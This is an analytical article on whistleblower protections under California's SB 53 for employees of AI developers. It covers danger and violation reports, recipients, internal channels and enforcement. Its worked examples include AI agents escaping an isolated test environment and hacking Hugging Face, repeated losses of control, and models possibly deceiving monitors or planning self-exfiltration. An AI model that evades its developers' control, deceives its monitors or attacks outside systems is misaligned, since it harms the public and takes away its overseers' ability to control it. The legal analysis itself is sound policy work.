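The whistleblower chapter protects two kinds of report by covered employees. In a danger report, the employee warns that the developer's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety by creating a catastrophic risk. In a violation report, the employee discloses that the developer has broken the transparency chapter. One letter to the Attorney General can contain both. Employees outside the covered group can make only violation reports, which section 1102.5 protects.

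### Reasonable cause to believe

For both kinds of report, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses the danger or the violation. This means that a sensible person who knew what she knew could have believed it at the time. If she meets this standard, she is protected even if she can't prove her claim or turns out to be wrong.

Suppose an evaluator runs a test in which a model seems to give working instructions for making a nerve agent, and she reports this to the Attorney General. A colleague later finds that a bug in the scoring program counted the model's refusals as successes. Her report was wrong, but the company still cannot legally punish her for it. If the colleague had shown her the bug before she wrote to the Attorney General, she would have had no reasonable cause for the report.

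The same should hold for reasonable mistakes about the law. Courts have not yet interpreted the duties in the transparency chapter, and an engineer who reads one differently from the company's lawyers may still have reasonable cause to think the company violated it.

A danger report concerns a risk, so the employee doesn't need to think that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose she thinks there is a one in ten chance that a model will escape the company's control, and a one in four chance that an escape would kill more than 50 people. Her estimates imply a 2.5% chance of catastrophe. The law sets no minimum probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A 2.5% chance of more than 50 deaths seems material.

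### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 10 deaths and 41 serious injuries would be enough. Because the definition includes development and storage, it can cover a model the company has not released.

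The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

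The Legislature excluded three sources of risk from the definition of catastrophic risk, including information that anyone could get in a substantially similar form from a public source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't rely on this exclusion by showing that a competitor's model gives the same answers. The Legislature also excluded harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to it.

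The remaining exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, is probably narrower than the San Francisco Public Press suggests. According to the Public Press, employees have no protection for raising concerns about federal agencies that accidentally kill people with an out-of-control AI system. But if a model evades its operator's control, the risk arguably comes at least partly from the model and the developer's work on it. An employee could also still report any breach of the transparency chapter.

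A fall in share value does not count towards the $1 billion threshold. If a model caused a panic that cut a company's market value by $5 billion, that loss alone would not make the risk catastrophic. This rule only affects what counts as property damage under the chapter, although the Public Press describes it as a limit on what a whistleblower could sue to recover.

A danger report requires a "specific and substantial" danger as well as a catastrophic risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal whistleblower law has used nearly the same phrase for decades, and that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe. SB 53 adds that requirement in the words that follow, "resulting from a catastrophic risk". A general fear that AI will one day escape human control is unlikely to be specific enough. An employee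 would do better to name the model, what it can do and which safeguard is missing.

The danger must also be to "public health or safety", which may weaken the property part of the definition. Suppose a model could steal $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone. That is a catastrophic risk, but the company could argue that it threatens only property. A court might well interpret "public safety" more broadly, especially since the Legislature told courts to construe the act liberally. Until one does, an employee who fears a purely financial disaster has less certain protection than one who fears deaths.

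### Foundation models and frontier models

SB 53's whistleblower and transparency chapters define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The transparency chapter's definition covers only frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the whistleblower chapter's covers all foundation models. An employee of a frontier developer can therefore make a danger report about a foundation model of any size.

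For example, a frontier developer might train a small model from scratch to run on phones, using 10^24 operations. If an evaluator found that it could coach a novice through making a pathogen, she could report the danger. A colleague outside the covered group probably could not, because the company owes no framework, transparency report or incident report for a model that small. (A fine-tuned version of a frontier model would still be a frontier model.)

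A foundation model must be general-purpose, whatever its size. A specialised tool trained only on protein sequences might not qualify, even if it were better than any chatbot at designing toxins.

### Violations of the transparency chapter

An employee can report a violation of the chapter no matter how little harm it could cause. For example, she could report that the company published a new model's transparency report without listing the languages the model supports, because the chapter requires that list. But she might not be protected if she reported a lawful practice that she expected to kill 40 people.

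LawAI lists more serious violations that any employee can now report, such as making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a critical safety incident, or failing to follow the company's own framework. Outsiders often cannot confirm these violations, as a dispute over OpenAI's recent models shows.

OpenAI's frontier AI framework, published in May 2026, commits the company to assess each new model and assign it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, found no tiers in the documents OpenAI published with three releases between June and September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The group accused OpenAI of breaking SB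 53 at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published documents whether the company skipped the assessments or did them and left out the results. If it skipped them, it seems to have broken its duty to follow its framework. If it left out the results, it may have broken its duty to publish a summary of them. An employee who worked on the releases would probably know which happened. She could report it with reasonable cause even if a court later accepted OpenAI's view of what the framework required.

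### Must harm already have happened?

An employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes the word "foreseeable", which would make little sense if the harm had to come first. A San Francisco Public Press table comparing SB 53 with other laws lists it as giving no protection before harm occurs, but that entry seems to be based on the list of critical safety incidents, which does not limit what employees may report.

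When the Public Press asked Senator Wiener in November 2025 whether the law protected reports made before harm occurred, he answered, "I think it would be before or after." He was right about reports made before harm, but those made afterwards are a little more complicated because the developer's activities must "pose" a danger, in the present tense. If a disaster is over and cannot happen again, a covered employee may have no danger left to report. But the company would usually have to report such a disaster to the state, and if it didn't, any employee could report that violation.

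Past harm matters when an employee accuses the company of hiding an incident. LawAI points out that a company usually has to report an incident only after someone has been hurt, with an exception for certain kinds of deception by a model. If a model escapes control for an hour and injures nobody, the company may have no duty to tell the state, and not reporting it would then not be a violation.

LawAI also criticises SB 53 for failing to protect people who warn of the risk of a critical safety incident. This criticism is right only for smaller incidents. If a covered employee fears that a loss of control could kill two people, her warning doesn't qualify as a report of danger, but if she fears it could kill 60, the chapter protects her whether she warns her manager or the Attorney General.

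### Hard cases

Many cases depend on a word or two that no court has interpreted. In the table, "protected" means that the statute protects the employee if she has reasonable cause for her belief and reports to someone on its list of recipients.

| What the employee reports | Result | Doubtful words |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon | Protected as a danger report if the safeguards are weak | "Expert-level" |
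| A model could cause a disaster with an expected toll of 49 deaths | Often protected as a danger report | "Risk" |
| A person could use a model for a deadly cyberattack | Not protected as a danger report if the person supervises the attack | "Meaningful" |
| A model could cause many deaths in separate incidents | Probably not protected as a danger report | "Single incident" |
| The company falsely states that it followed its framework | Protected as a violation report, for any employee of a large frontier developer | "Materially" |
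| A chatbot harms children | Not protected as a danger report, but perhaps under section 1102.5 | None, since the harm fits no item on the list |

**Biological weapons.** The weapons item on the list covers help given to a person, so the model does not have to act alone. The company might argue that the help was not expert-level, or that the model only repeated a published method. Those arguments would be weaker if the model had worked out why a user's experiment was failing and how to fix it, which no textbook could do. The danger must also be substantial. There may be little danger to report if the company has tightly restricted access to the model and is removing its ability to give such help. The danger is much clearer if the company plans to release the model next week with a filter that testers can easily get around.

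SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths applies to what could happen, so a covered employee could report a risk even if its expected toll, which is an average, is lower. Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of killing nobody and a 20% chance of killing 245 people. The expected toll is 49, but an employee could report the risk because the attack could kill far more than 50 people. LawAI objects that a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report under this threshold. That objection is stronger when the number of possible deaths is limited, for example if a model could endanger only the 49 people working in a particular mine.

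**Cyberattacks by people.** The definition leaves out cyberattacks carried out under human "oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI reads this as excluding every cyberattack that a human directs, however large, but directing an attack is different from supervising it. A hacker who approves each step of an attack is clearly supervising it. Someone who types one instruction and leaves a thousand agents to work for two days has directed the attack but hardly supervised it. A covered employee who warned about that kind of use would have a reasonable argument for protection. If the company had not done the cyber offence testing its framework required, she could report that violation too, whether or not a human directed the attack.

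**Separate incidents.** Suppose a model gives expert help to 20 poisoners who do not know each other, and each kills three people with a chemical weapon. The 60 deaths arise from 20 incidents. LawAI thinks the single-incident rule could exclude many such risks, and the bill's history supports that reading, because the Legislature removed the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct" from the definition. It is less clear how the rule applies if a model escapes once and then disrupts 30 hospitals over several months. An employee could argue that the escape is the single incident from which all the deaths arise.

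**False statements.** If a large frontier developer announces that it completed every test its framework requires, an engineer who knows that it abandoned one can report this without showing that anyone is in danger. The company could reply that one missing test was not material, or that its spokesperson made the statement reasonably and in good faith because a manager had misinformed him. If either is true, the company may not have broken the law, but the engineer would still be protected as long as she had reasonable cause to think it had.

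**Harm to children.** An employee who wants to report that a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself would have to find a violation of a law other than SB 53 and rely on section 1102.5. The chatbot has not helped to make a weapon, escaped control or committed one of the crimes on the list, and each case would probably be a separate incident. She might succeed, because lawsuits against OpenAI would make it easier to show that her suspicion was reasonable, even though they do not prove that the company broke the law. By November 2026 at least eight states had sued OpenAI over claims that its chatbot was hurting children and deceiving adults (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

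### Could an employee have reported the Hugging Face intrusion in advance?

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General filed against the company in November. OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

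Sayidali and her co-authors find it unclear whether an employee who had foreseen the intrusion and warned the government would have had protection. Suppose an engineer responsible for containing the agents realises in early July that they can reach the internet and that nobody is watching them closely, and she writes to the Attorney General. She is probably a covered employee.

Her danger report easily fits two items on the list, because the agents could evade their developer's control and carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human supervision. Showing that the harm would be large enough is harder. If she warned only that the agents might break into another technology company, she would struggle to show a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Even if she could show a risk of $1 billion in damage, the company could argue that public health and safety were not in danger.

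She would have a better case if she warned that agents this good at hacking could reach almost anything connected to the internet, including hospitals and power grids. But the broader her warning, the more easily the company could call it unspecific, so she would need to explain why these particular agents might attack something that people's lives depend on.

An engineer who knew that OpenAI's agents had escaped several times would have had much firmer grounds for her fear than one who had only read about the possibility. The Attorney General alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other parties' resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI has also told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A court would consider what the engineer could reasonably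 have believed before the attack, so the limited harm at Hugging Face would not count against her.

The engineer might have been safer reporting a violation of SB 53's transparency chapter. Sayidali and colleagues leave out such reports when they describe the law as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. By July OpenAI had published its frontier AI framework, which the chapter required to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. If OpenAI had promised monitoring in the framework and the engineer knew it was missing, she could have reported the broken promise without estimating how many people might die.

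The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The engineer could also have reported such a statement under SB 53 if she knew that it was false and that it concerned catastrophic risk. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but OpenAI could still have described its own safeguards inaccurately.

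After the attack, an employee would have had less to report under SB 53. OpenAI itself disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, and the state did not consider it a reportable incident. Before the state gave its view, an employee might reasonably have thought that the agents had deceived OpenAI's monitors in a way the company had to report, but that belief would have been much harder to defend afterwards. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, according to Constantin, and these did not trigger the law either. Pho reports that Wiener has since called California's choice of a narrower law than SB 1047 a mistake.

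### Is the threshold too high?

LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage people from reporting. AI risks are new and hard to quantify, and an employee may have to estimate the casualties, decide whether a single incident would cause them, and decide whether the danger is one the law lists, perhaps without a lawyer. If she gets this badly wrong, she could lose her job. The reasonable-cause standard helps if she overestimates the harm, but not if she correctly predicts 30 deaths, which is below the threshold. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough under New York's general whistleblower law.

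The main case for a high threshold is that lawmakers had to act on limited evidence. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote, says that early rules may prove useless, while waiting could leave the public unprepared. In response, the bill imposed light duties that applied only to the most extreme risks. Its supporters argued that the companies themselves were warning of these risks but had no duty to tell the public how they managed them. Smaller harms are also more likely to fall under existing laws, such as consumer protection law.

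Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, thought even the catastrophic threshold in an earlier draft was too vague. In a letter quoted in the same analysis, it complained that the definition left room for "subjective interpretation by whistleblowers or regulators" and that companies could face investigations over what a model might do. The Legislature later narrowed the definition. But any law that protects warnings has to protect claims about what might happen, because employees who had to wait until a model had demonstrably caused a disaster would report it too late to prevent it.

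The argument for a high threshold is stronger for companies' duties than for employees' protection. Writing a framework and assessing every model against it costs a company money even when nothing is wrong. An employee's report is much less of a burden, since it goes to a few recipients and the Attorney General can decide not to pursue it. The Legislature could have kept the high threshold for companies and protected employees who reported any specific and substantial danger to public safety.

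A broader law would also have had a drawback, because someone would have had to read the extra reports. The California Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to do its work under an earlier version of the bill. A few hundred reports about ordinary product faults could easily distract a team of that size from a serious one.

Even so, the threshold seems too high for the law's purpose. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. Some of the most useful evidence will come from near misses and from failures that did limited damage, like the one at Hugging Face. Employees who see these failures coming may not be able to show that more than 50 people were at risk.

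## Who can receive a report, and what happens to it?

An employee with a danger or a violation to report must also take it to a recipient the law recognises. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to any of the following:

- the Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee, such as her manager
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

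Employees can report to any of these recipients. A safety researcher, for example, may write to the Attorney General without first warning her manager or showing that an internal complaint failed.

Section 1102.5 allows more recipients, but only for suspected violations of law. An employee may report to any government or law enforcement agency, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the violation, even if that colleague is not a covered employee. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, explains that the section also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

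| Recipient | Danger report by a covered employee | Violation report by any employee |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Federal agency | Protected | Protected |
| California Office of Emergency Services (OES) or local police | Not protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Doubtful | Doubtful, but probably protected if given to a committee inquiry |
| State legislator | Not protected | Doubtful, but probably protected if given to a committee inquiry |
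| Manager | Protected | Protected |
| Colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | Protected only if the colleague is also a covered employee | Protected |
| Journalist, campaign group or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

An employee could easily misjudge which colleagues can receive a protected report. A safety researcher who tells one of the company's lawyers that a model is dangerous may not be protected if the lawyer deals only with employment disputes and has no authority over her. If he helps decide how the company handles such risks, he is probably a covered employee himself, in which case the law protects her.

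Because managers can receive protected reports, an employee can make one in the course of ordinary work. For example, she might write in a pre-release review that testers can bypass the filter that stops a model from helping to make a pathogen. If she posts the same warning in a chat channel read by 2,000 colleagues, including her manager, the company might argue that it disciplined her for telling everyone else.

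### Federal authorities and Congress

Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. The rest of the act suggests California's, since it requires the Attorney General to send the California Legislature a yearly report on what covered employees have disclosed. The ambiguity matters little to employees, because the US Attorney General qualifies anyway as a federal authority.

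Whether Congress is a "federal authority" matters more. SB 53 does not define the term, and both Luskin and LawAI doubt that it includes members of Congress. An employee could argue that Congress is a federal body with the power to investigate, and that courts must interpret the act broadly. The company could reply that a single member of the House has no authority over an AI developer. Section 1102.5 has a clause on testimony, so it would probably protect an engineer who told a congressional hearing that her company had violated its framework. The whistleblower chapter has no similar clause, so a colleague who told the same hearing about a danger that broke no law would have to rely on the term "federal authority".

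SB 53 does not protect a covered employee who reports a danger to a state legislator, because legislators are not on its list of recipients.

### The Office of Emergency Services

OES receives companies' reports of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not protect employees for reporting dangers to OES. This difference seems to result from how the bill was drafted. Under the July 2025 version, the Attorney General would also have received the companies' incident reports, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Legislature later moved those reports to OES but left OES off the list of recipients for employees' reports.

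SB 53 directs California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) to create a system for frontier developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), a summary for lawyers, instead describes OES as responsible for creating a reporting system for whistleblowers. An employee who relied on the summary and warned OES about a danger that broke no law could lose her protection because she had reported to the wrong office.

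Even an employee who reports an actual incident to OES may be at risk if she reports it too soon. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on Monday and injures someone, and an engineer uses the OES portal on Tuesday. If no further injury is imminent, the company has 15 days to report, so it may not yet have broken any law, in which case section 1102.5 would not apply. If she is a covered employee and fears a much larger accident, she would be safer sending the same account to the Attorney General.

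The act requires OES to review incident reports from developers but only permits it to review those from the public (it "may" do so). A contractor who uses the portal therefore has no guarantee that anyone will consider her report.

### The press and the public

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists journalists as recipients, and LawAI points out that SB 53 makes no explicit exception even for imminent danger. Suppose a covered employee warns the Attorney General on Monday that a model due for release on Friday could help novices make a nerve agent. By Thursday she has heard nothing, so she gives an interview to a newspaper. The company still may not punish her for reporting to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not stop it from firing her for the interview.

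The act also leaves most confidentiality terms in force. A developer may not use a contract to prevent a protected report, but it can still enforce an employee's promise not to speak to reporters or, under a non-disparagement agreement, not to criticise the company.

It is reasonable to argue that employees should go to the government first, because a public account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same, and officials can check a confidential warning before it frightens anyone. That argument is weaker once officials have received a warning and not acted. The Legislature could have protected public disclosure only in that situation, which would still have given employees a reason to report confidentially first.

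### What happens to a report to the Attorney General?

Covered employees can report dangers to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline under SB 53. The hotline is older than SB 53. Section 1102.7 of the Labor Code set it up for reports of possible violations of law and breaches of a company's duties to its shareholders, investors or employees. If an evaluator finds that her company is about to release a model that can coach a novice through making a pathogen, and that the company skipped a test its framework required, she can report both the danger and the skipped test in one call.

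The Attorney General must then refer the call to "the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation", according to section 1102.7 in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. For the skipped test, that is presumably the Attorney General's own office, because nobody else can sue for the penalty. The right authority for the pathogen warning is less clear. LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic risks from AI, though the FBI or a public health agency might be interested in this warning.

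SB 53 also allows the Attorney General to send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or an appropriate state agency, so the report could still reach the Office of Emergency Services (OES). Before sending it, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Those risks might justify, for example, removing instructions for making a pathogen before passing on the warning.

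Neither law sets a deadline for handling a report, so if the company plans to release the model in a week, the state has no duty to reach a view by then. The Attorney General also does not have to tell the evaluator what he has done, whereas a large frontier developer must send monthly updates to employees who use its internal channel.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the covered employees' reports that his office has reviewed. No official count is due before then, and the first could omit many reports because it need not include those made to managers or federal agencies, or violation reports from employees outside the covered group. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. If only two or three people reported in 2026,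 he may be able to disclose little more than the number.

### Can the state keep the employee's name secret?

During the initial review of a call to the hotline, section 1102.7 requires the Attorney General, or the agency that receives the referral, to keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and her employer. LawAI's criticism that the government channels have no anonymity or confidentiality requirements is therefore too strong for the hotline. But the section does not define how long the initial review lasts, and it does not clearly apply to someone who writes a letter.

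After that, her protection is weaker. Reports from covered employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so neither her employer nor a journalist can use that law to obtain one. The exemption does not cover what an investigator tells the company. If the evaluator was one of four people who knew about the skipped test, a question about it could reveal that one of the four had talked. The company might also seek the report as evidence if the state sued.

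SB 53's exemption also does not apply to violation reports from employees outside the covered group, though the general exemption for the Attorney General's investigative files may protect those reports.

### Trade secrets in a confidential report

A useful report will often contain material the company considers a trade secret, such as unpublished test results. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity applies to any individual, so it covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

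The immunity covers trade-secret suits but does not stop an employer from dismissing someone, so it does not remove the trade-secret exception in section 1102.5. An accountant who reports a violation and sends secret test results as proof should be safe from a trade-secret suit, but he could still lose his job. The immunity also applies to disclosure, so a court might treat an employee who copied thousands of unrelated files differently.

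The federal trade-secret immunity requires a suspected violation, so a covered employee who reports a lawful danger has to rely mainly on SB 53. Under SB 53, the company cannot enforce a confidentiality agreement to prevent her report, and a court would probably treat a trade-secret suit over the report as retaliation. But SB 53 cannot override federal law, so some risk of a federal claim remains. She would be in a stronger position if the same facts also gave her reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

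### What can the Attorney General do about it?

If an employee's report leads to proof that a large frontier developer broke the transparency chapter, the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. The act does not explain how to count violations. If a company skipped the same promised test for three models, the Attorney General could argue that it owed up to $3 million. Even that is only 0.6% of $500 million, the yearly revenue threshold for a large developer, so a company may worry more about an investigation than about the fine.

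Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify that companies keep their commitments. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group fears that the state will act only in fairly egregious cases.

The Attorney General is in a weaker position when a report describes a danger that breaks no law. LawAI finds that he has no clear mandate to intervene, and that OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even a substantial one it has found in a model already in use. But a large developer must keep any safeguards it promised in its framework, so the Attorney General might check a danger report against the framework for a broken commitment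 that he could sue over.

If he found none, he could still pass the warning on, question the company or publicise the problem. He might also try older laws, such as the law of public nuisance. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community, even if it breaks no specific safety rule. California is now testing whether a public nuisance claim can succeed against an AI developer.

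### What did the state do in 2026?

In an undated note on the law, Gray and Noveroske, lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, wrote that Cal OES had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details in the meantime. Cal OES has since opened a secure portal for reports of critical safety incidents and for companies' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Its page does not mention reports of danger from employees or direct employees to the Attorney General.

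The Attorney General's office does not seem to have published any form or guidance specific to SB 53 by early December 2026. The Labor Commissioner's model notice, which took effect a year before the act, gives the hotline's number but describes it as a line for reporting violations of law. A covered employee who relied on that notice would not learn that she could also call about a danger that breaks no law, although her company must separately tell her about her rights under SB 53.

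LawAI urged both offices to obtain specialist expertise and work closely together. Michael Chen, who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, now works at OES, a small sign that the office is gaining such expertise. Ziosi and colleagues see how California sorts information about AI incidents as one of the early choices that will shape how it manages these risks for years. They also want the state to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Employees could supply some of it, especially about incidents that companies do not have to report.

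After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to mention it, and concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer. Company insiders are most likely to know. The law's testing exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to provoke it, so KQED was wrong to report that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, which measured how well its models could hack.

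The state seems to have brought no case for SB 53's civil penalty in 2026, although outsiders called for enforcement early. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) covered a February accusation that OpenAI broke the law when it released GPT-5.3 Codex, and OpenAI denied the accusation. The Midas Project later made a complaint about three subsequent releases. Neither accusation proves a violation, and the state may have investigated without announcing it.

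### Does the suit against OpenAI rely on SB 53?

On 16 November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. On the front of the complaint, he cites the unfair competition law and a provision on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law allows the state to sue over business practices that violate other statutes. But the complaint's introduction and the Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), mainly allege that OpenAI misled the public and endangered it by testing models without adequate safeguards.

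Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws. The state did not consider the Hugging Face intrusion a reportable incident under SB 53. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines, and Bonta is also seeking an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. He alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, which would violate SB 53 only if its published framework made the same commitments.

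If the courts accept the nuisance claim, the Attorney General will have a firmer basis for acting on reports of danger. The precedent might not cover every such report, because this suit followed actual attacks on other organisations. A judge could be more reluctant to restrain a company because of one employee's prediction.

Attorney General Bonta does not credit a whistleblower in the introduction to the complaint. He relies there on OpenAI's own admissions, including some it made to his office, and quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". That warning is general and contains no information about the attacks. An insider may still have helped in private, and Bonta would have had good reason not to mention it.

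Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. He alleges that it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An engineer who had worked on containing the agents could help investigators by telling them which logs exist and what to ask for. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reasonably believed that her information disclosed a violation of law.

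## What internal reporting channels must companies provide?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, since an employee who reports to her manager is protected but not anonymous. Smaller frontier developers don't have to offer anonymous reporting, but they too must tell covered employees about their rights.

In June 2024, before California required anonymous reporting channels, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for them in an open letter, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies.

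### What the law requires of the channel

Section 1107.1(e) of the Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires a large frontier developer to:

- run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously
- accept reports of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and of violations of the transparency chapter
- update the person who made the report every month on the investigation and on what the company has done in response
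- share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter

LawAI considers the quarterly sharing the most important feature, because it shows the board what employees are worried about and helps it oversee whoever runs the channel. The sharing also makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

The company doesn't have to share an employee's report with an officer or director whom she accuses of wrongdoing. This gives her only limited protection, because the law doesn't forbid anyone to show that person the report. A chief executive accused of hiding a test result, for example, could still see it.

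The company must send updates on its investigation, so it presumably has to investigate. But the law sets no deadline for finishing and does not require the company to fix the problem or offer an appeal. If a large developer had no internal reporting channel, any employee could report that violation under section 1102.5. The company would not face SB 53's $1 million civil penalty, which applies only to breaches of the transparency chapter.

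### One report over three months

Suppose an evaluator learns on 2 March that her company released a model without running a biological-weapons test that its published framework requires. She uses her own phone to report the missing test anonymously on the company's hotline website. The site gives her a case number and a password.

A company can update an employee without knowing her name by using a system where it posts messages to her case and she logs in to read them and reply. An email account she created for the purpose would also work, but a locked suggestion box would not, because the company could not reply to her.

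The company must send her a first update by early April. It might write that two investigators have the case and that it has taken no action yet. Later that month, an investigator asks her through the website how she knows that nobody ran the test. A precise answer would help the investigation but might reveal who she is.

In early May the company writes that she was right and that it has scheduled the test. In early June it writes that the model passed and that it has closed the case. The law does not specify when updates may stop, but a company would probably stop at this point.

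The directors may still not have heard about her report. If the company gave them its first-quarter briefing in February, it could argue that the next one was not due until 30 June, almost four months after she reported. Monthly and quarterly deadlines are too slow for a model that is due for release next week. An employee with an urgent warning would do better to go straight to the Attorney General.

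### Can the company work out who reported?

A company can often narrow down who sent an anonymous report without any technical tracing. Suppose an evaluator reports a missing test at a company with 4,000 employees, where only the 80 the company considers covered can use the channel. If nine of those 80 worked on the release, and two of the nine had complained about the missing test in a meeting, the company could draw up a short list of suspects.

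LawAI expects that companies will be able to identify many anonymous reporters, especially if other employees can't use the channel, and notes that the law does not explicitly bar companies from trying. Opening the channel to all 4,000 employees would protect anonymity a little, because the report might then have come from someone who overheard a conversation. It would help much less if the report contained details that only nine people knew.

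A company would also find it hard to limit the channel to covered employees without weakening their anonymity. It cannot check whether an unnamed person is a covered employee, so it would have to put the form behind a staff login, which could record who opened it. Letting everyone use the channel seems simpler and safer. Section 1102.5 would then protect an accountant who used it to report a violation, as LawAI points out, but SB 53 does not clearly give the accountant a right to use the channel.

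An employee can protect herself by leaving out details that few people know. But a vague report is harder to investigate, and the company may close it for lack of information.

### Good faith and reasonable cause

A covered employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or a violation. Good faith requires only honesty. To be protected from retaliation under section 1107.1(a), she must also have reasonable cause for her belief.

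For example, a researcher reads a transcript in which a model writes that it plans to copy itself to an outside server, and she reports it the same evening. She did not scroll up to the instructions, in which a colleague had told the model to play a rogue AI in a story. Her report was honest, so she was entitled to use the channel, and the company owes her monthly updates. But if the company identifies her and dismisses her for the report, it could argue that she had no reasonable cause for her belief. LawAI criticises the law for this mismatch between the standard for using the channel and the standard for protection from retaliation.

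The gap is fairly small because most honest reports will meet the lenient reasonable cause standard. It could still discourage reporting, since an employee unsure about a danger can't easily tell whether a court would find her belief reasonable. There is a good case for protecting every honest report made through the channel, because a careless report takes the company a few hours to check and an internal channel should catch half-formed worries early.

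The list of protected recipients may leave another gap. Inside the company, section 1107.1(a) protects reports to someone with authority over the employee or to another covered employee who can investigate. If an outside firm runs the hotline and passes reports to a compliance officer who usually handles expense fraud, the company might argue that neither the firm nor the officer is on the list. That argument would probably fail, because an officer who investigates reports of catastrophic risk is arguably responsible for addressing that risk and would therefore be a covered employee. A court would also be reluctant to let a company punish someone for using a channel the law required it to provide.

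### What makes a channel "reasonable"?

SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI worries that a company could put its own lawyers or an executive who might be the subject of a report in charge. LawAI is also concerned that the law does not specify how to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential.

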